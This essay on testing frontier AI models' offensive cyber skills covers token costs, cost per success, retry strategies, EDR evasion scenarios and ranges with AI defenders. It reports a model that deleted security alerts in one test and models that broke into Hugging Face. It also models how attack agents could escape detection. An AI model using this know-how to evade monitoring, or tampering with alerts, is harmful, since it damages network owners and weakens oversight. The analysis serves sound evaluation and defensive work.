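OpenAI already updates its system cards after publishing them. In September 2026 it corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because the original tests were misconfigured. A week later it added an appendix about dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. GPT-6 Astra already had a Critical rating, so dots couldn't have raised it. But for a model with a lower rating, a product that keeps the model running all the time should prompt a new test.

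The model can change too. AISI concluded from the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. Companies should therefore rate a later version of a model on its own results, even if it keeps the old name.

Constant retesting would be expensive, and customers need some stability in what a model will and won't do. But OpenAI may already do much of the necessary testing, because it compares each new model with older ones in its cards, and it says the older models' scores may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. OpenAI could review an older model's rating whenever one of these comparisons, or a new scaffold, raised its scores substantially, and should do so for as long as it offers the model.

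Open-weight models are harder to deal with because a developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the latest planned release date for its weights, after running only a selection of their tests. Anyone with the weights could later add better compaction, a larger budget or further training. A higher rating then could warn defenders, but it couldn't restore safeguards on the model. The tests before release therefore need the largest budgets.

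## What long runs cost, and whether they would work on a defended network

At 2026 prices, even a small criminal group could afford more tokens than most security tests allow an agent. But network defenders might catch the agent long before it used them all.

### What a run costs

AISI and Irregular published the cost of the long runs in their joint study. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, adds prices for full runs on The Last Ones:

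| Test | Limit per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI narrow tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, always under $60 |
| Irregular, easier challenges | 1,000 turns | Under $1 on average |
| Irregular, medium and most hard challenges | 1,000 turns | Up to $20 on average |
| Irregular, a few of the hardest | 1,000 turns | Close to $100 |
| The Last Ones, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | 100 million tokens | About $85 |
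| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 100 million tokens | About $46 |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 100 million tokens | $1.19 |

AISI based the range prices on each model developer's advertised rates. It ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

GLM-5.2 got about as far through the range as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the price. DeepSeek V4-Pro, by far the cheapest, didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but those runs would be of little use if they all stalled at the same step.

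Instead of running an agent, an attacker could pay a person. The 2025 paper *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* puts the cost of professional testers at $60 an hour, compared with $18 for some versions of ARTEMIS, the agent system it introduces. ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten professionals in the study on a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

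AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. That would pay for 14 runs at the Opus price, or about 1.4 billion tokens. At that price, a model that finished more than about 7 percent of its runs would be cheaper than the expert. Criminals may pay different rates, and the expert might also fail, but a real attacker could clearly afford runs capped at 100 million tokens.

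A novice may have no human alternative to an agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reused challenges from an earlier experiment in which people with eight hours and a 2025 chatbot had almost never solved the harder ones. An agent running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

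Token prices leave out the risk of losing access to the model. The developer of a closed model can monitor an account and cut it off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes automatic checks that can stop an agent's work, and warns that they may sometimes interrupt legitimate long-running tasks. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately avoids such checks. The largest token budgets may therefore be most realistic for open-weight models that are some months behind the frontier.

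### Cost per success

Most runs may fail, so a successful break-in can cost an attacker more than a single run. Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $85 each and three succeed, the cost per success is about $283.

With a very small token budget, cost per success is high because almost every attempt stops before the agent can finish. The cost falls as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from or reached a step it can't do. AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their difficult challenges.

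AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million, can show where the lowest point might fall. Suppose its success rate S rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, and every failed attempt runs to the cap. The average attempt under a cap of t tokens then uses

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − S(u)) du

and the number of tokens per success is A(t)/S(t):

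| Cap | Success rate | Average tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1% | 1.2 million | 116 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 2 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 2.9 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 8.9 million | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 39 million | 129 million |

The cost per success is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens. AISI suggests that testers look for this low point to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. But in this example, a tester who followed that advice would report a success rate of 8 percent for a model that can reach 30 percent. The easy tasks determine where the low point falls, so the method is safer for one hard task or for a group of tasks that need similar budgets.

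Newer models have mostly lowered the cost per success. OpenAI reports that the cost per success on Irregular's CyScenarioBench fell by a factor of 2.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The average success rate rose from 9 to 26 percent, a factor of 2.9, so the cost per attempt barely changed and the saving came from failing less often. Irregular found no further saving with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at equal token prices, but that comparison leaves out failed runs.

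### One long attempt or 25 short ones

For the price of one 50-million-token attempt, an attacker could make 25 attempts of 2 million tokens. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed

1 − 0.95²⁵ = 72 percent

of the time, compared with 30 percent for the single long attempt. On these figures, long runs look like a waste of money.

But the 5 percent is an average over many tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, short runs succeed half the time on 10 and never on the other 90. The average is still 5 percent, but 25 short tries at each task would solve only those 10 tasks, while one long run at each would solve 30. The short tries can match the long run only if they have some chance of success on about 30 of the 100 tasks. They would have no chance on The Last Ones, because no model has finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

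The 72 percent figure applies to an attacker who doesn't care which network they get into. If the attacker picks 25 networks at random and makes one short attempt at each, every attempt has a 5 percent chance, even if the model can't break into most of the networks. On average, the attacker breaks into 1.25 networks, compared with 0.3 for one long attempt.

The right test budget therefore depends on the attacker. Short runs on many networks would suit a test of opportunistic crime, such as extorting any company with weak security. A test of an attacker set on one target, such as a hospital or a ministry, needs runs as long as that attacker could pay for.

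### Why detection favours skill over patience

In December 2025, Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that models' ability to work for long periods was the main force behind the growing cybersecurity risk (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). He also thought that brute-force attacks relying on this ability were easier to defend against: "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." If so, scores from undefended ranges overstate what long runs would achieve against a defended network.

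The retry model from earlier can show how much. Suppose that defenders notice each failed try with probability d, and that they throw the attacker out as soon as they notice one. An agent with unlimited tries and per-step skill p then completes n steps with probability

(p / (p + d(1 − p)))ⁿ

For a 32-step attack, this gives:

| Chance that defenders notice a failed try | Agent with p = 0.7 | Agent with p = 0.9 |
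|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 87% | 97% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% | 26% | 70% |
| 20% | 7% | 49% |

On an undefended network, both agents always finish if they have enough tokens. When defenders notice one failure in ten, the more skilled agent finishes nearly three times as often, and a larger budget can't close the gap. Gains that came from extra tries should therefore carry over to defended networks less well than gains from better models. (Defenders may also notice successful steps, which would lower both columns.)

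OpenAI gives a similar argument as one reason for scoring CVE-Bench on single attempts: a model that succeeds consistently may escape detection systems that look for large numbers of attempts.

An attacker can also do much of the trial and error away from the target's network. Anyone who wants to break into a common browser or database can install a copy and work on it for days without the target's defenders seeing anything. An attacker could develop attack chains like GPT-6 Astra's, which were against a hardened browser and operating system, in this way. Long runs are still useful for this work, and only the finished exploit has to be used on the target. Guessing passwords or exploring an unfamiliar network is much harder to practise in private.

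### Tests in which noise has a cost

AISI's first two ranges have no defenders, so a noisy failure only uses up tokens. A few other tests penalise noise. In OpenAI's EDR Evasion scenario, the agent has to find out what the network's security software looks for and then avoid triggering it. (EDR, or endpoint detection and response, is software that watches individual machines for signs of an attack.) If the agent sets off too many defences at once, the scenario locks it out for a while.

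GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Thinking all failed this scenario. In its early attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered so many alerts that it could not finish. It then found an unintended way to delete the alerts, which OpenAI blocked. GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass.

GPT-5.5's pass is weak evidence that it could stay hidden in a real network. One success in 16 trials is enough to pass, and a failed trial doesn't make anyone more alert during the next. The lockout is also temporary, so an agent can wait for it to end, whereas a real security team might remove the attacker permanently. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.5's results on the range as a whole to its persistence, which would be less useful under a stricter penalty.

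Irregular's scores suggest that models have become much better at long attacks without becoming better at hiding:

| Model | Average success on evasion challenges | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later retest | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at the network and vulnerability challenges, so the two challenges it never solved, out of 22, must both have been about evasion. These challenges are narrow and don't measure how visible an agent becomes over a long attack. But some CyScenarioBench scenarios include monitoring that reacts to the agent, so the models' progress there can't all have come from undefended networks.

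Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* lists operational security, the ability to avoid exposure, among the model's remaining limits in real attacks. Irregular repeated the criticism for GPT-5.6 Sol and added that the model does worse when it must decide quickly. An undefended range rarely tests quick decision-making, because no defender responds while the agent thinks. On a defended network, an agent that has just set off an alarm may have only minutes to act.

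### Ranges with a live defender

Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

One way to lower the cost is to use an AI agent as the defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two professional training networks, first undefended and then with Opus 4.6 defending as well:

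| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| One company, about 20 machines | 11 machines taken over in 4 hours 11 minutes | 6 machines taken over in 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Two organisations, about 15 machines | Both taken over in about 48 hours, across five sessions | None taken over in 6 hours 53 minutes |

On the company network, a defender changed the users' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker found a new administrator password in the logs. The attack took three times as long but still gave the attacker control of the company's user accounts. If the researchers had stopped the run after eight hours, they would have concluded that the defence had held.

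In the other network, the defender detected the attacker within 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get back in, and every attempt failed.

The defender may be only part of the reason for that result. In the first undefended session, the attacker took over only 3 machines in just over four hours. The researchers also repeated the defended test with a smaller model as the defender. It put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, but the attacker still took over nothing. The researchers attribute the attacker's failure in that test mainly to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords.

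Each combination of network and defending model had only one run. The defender started 30 minutes early, with administrator passwords and a full map of the network. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, so they have a commercial interest in the approach.

The same team got stronger results on two simpler networks, where defenders covering every machine cut the attacker's captured flags from 6 to 0 and from 20 to 0 in one-hour sessions. But on the larger of the two, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. A company that defended itself this way would shut down its own business, so tests with live defenders need to check that the network still works for ordinary users.

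*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines fixed rules, which respond at once to known threats, with a language model that looks for less obvious ones by connecting evidence over time. It was tested on two live ranges with seven kinds of attack, and it also remained effective when attackers compromised the network repeatedly. This matters for long runs because an agent can try again after a defender removes it. However, seven prepared attack chains are an easier test than an agent that keeps changing its approach.

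### How well real networks are watched

Matin's remark assumes a defended network, which many organisations don't have. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes Andrew Rubin, chief executive of the security company Illumio, as saying that organisations no longer have time to detect and respond to an attack before it does damage. Rubin's company sells protection against such attacks, but the incident behind the article supports his concern. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had turned off their safety guardrails.

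AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which agents attacked a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

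Whether retries are noticed can depend on which security tools the network's owner has installed. Even the better system only raised alerts, which someone still has to read and act on in time. On networks with little monitoring and slow responses, scores from undefended ranges may be a reasonable guide to how well an agent would do. AISI similarly limited its conclusion about GPT-5.5, saying that the model's success on The Last Ones may indicate that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access.

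There are still no good measurements of how visible AI attackers are to defenders. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) leaves the question to future work, but notes that its agents' logs already contain behaviour that standard security tools look for. AISI could start by adding ordinary monitoring software to The Last Ones, set to record alerts without responding to them. It could then plot success against the number of alerts a defender would tolerate, as it now does against tokens. If most successful runs set off hundreds of alerts before the halfway point, larger token budgets would add little on a closely monitored network.

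The agents in those runs would have had no reason to avoid setting off alerts, so AISI would also need some runs in which the agent is told that alerts count against it. Avoiding alerts would probably take more tokens, since the agent would have to study each machine before acting. Agents with a small token budget could therefore set off more alerts than they would with a larger one.
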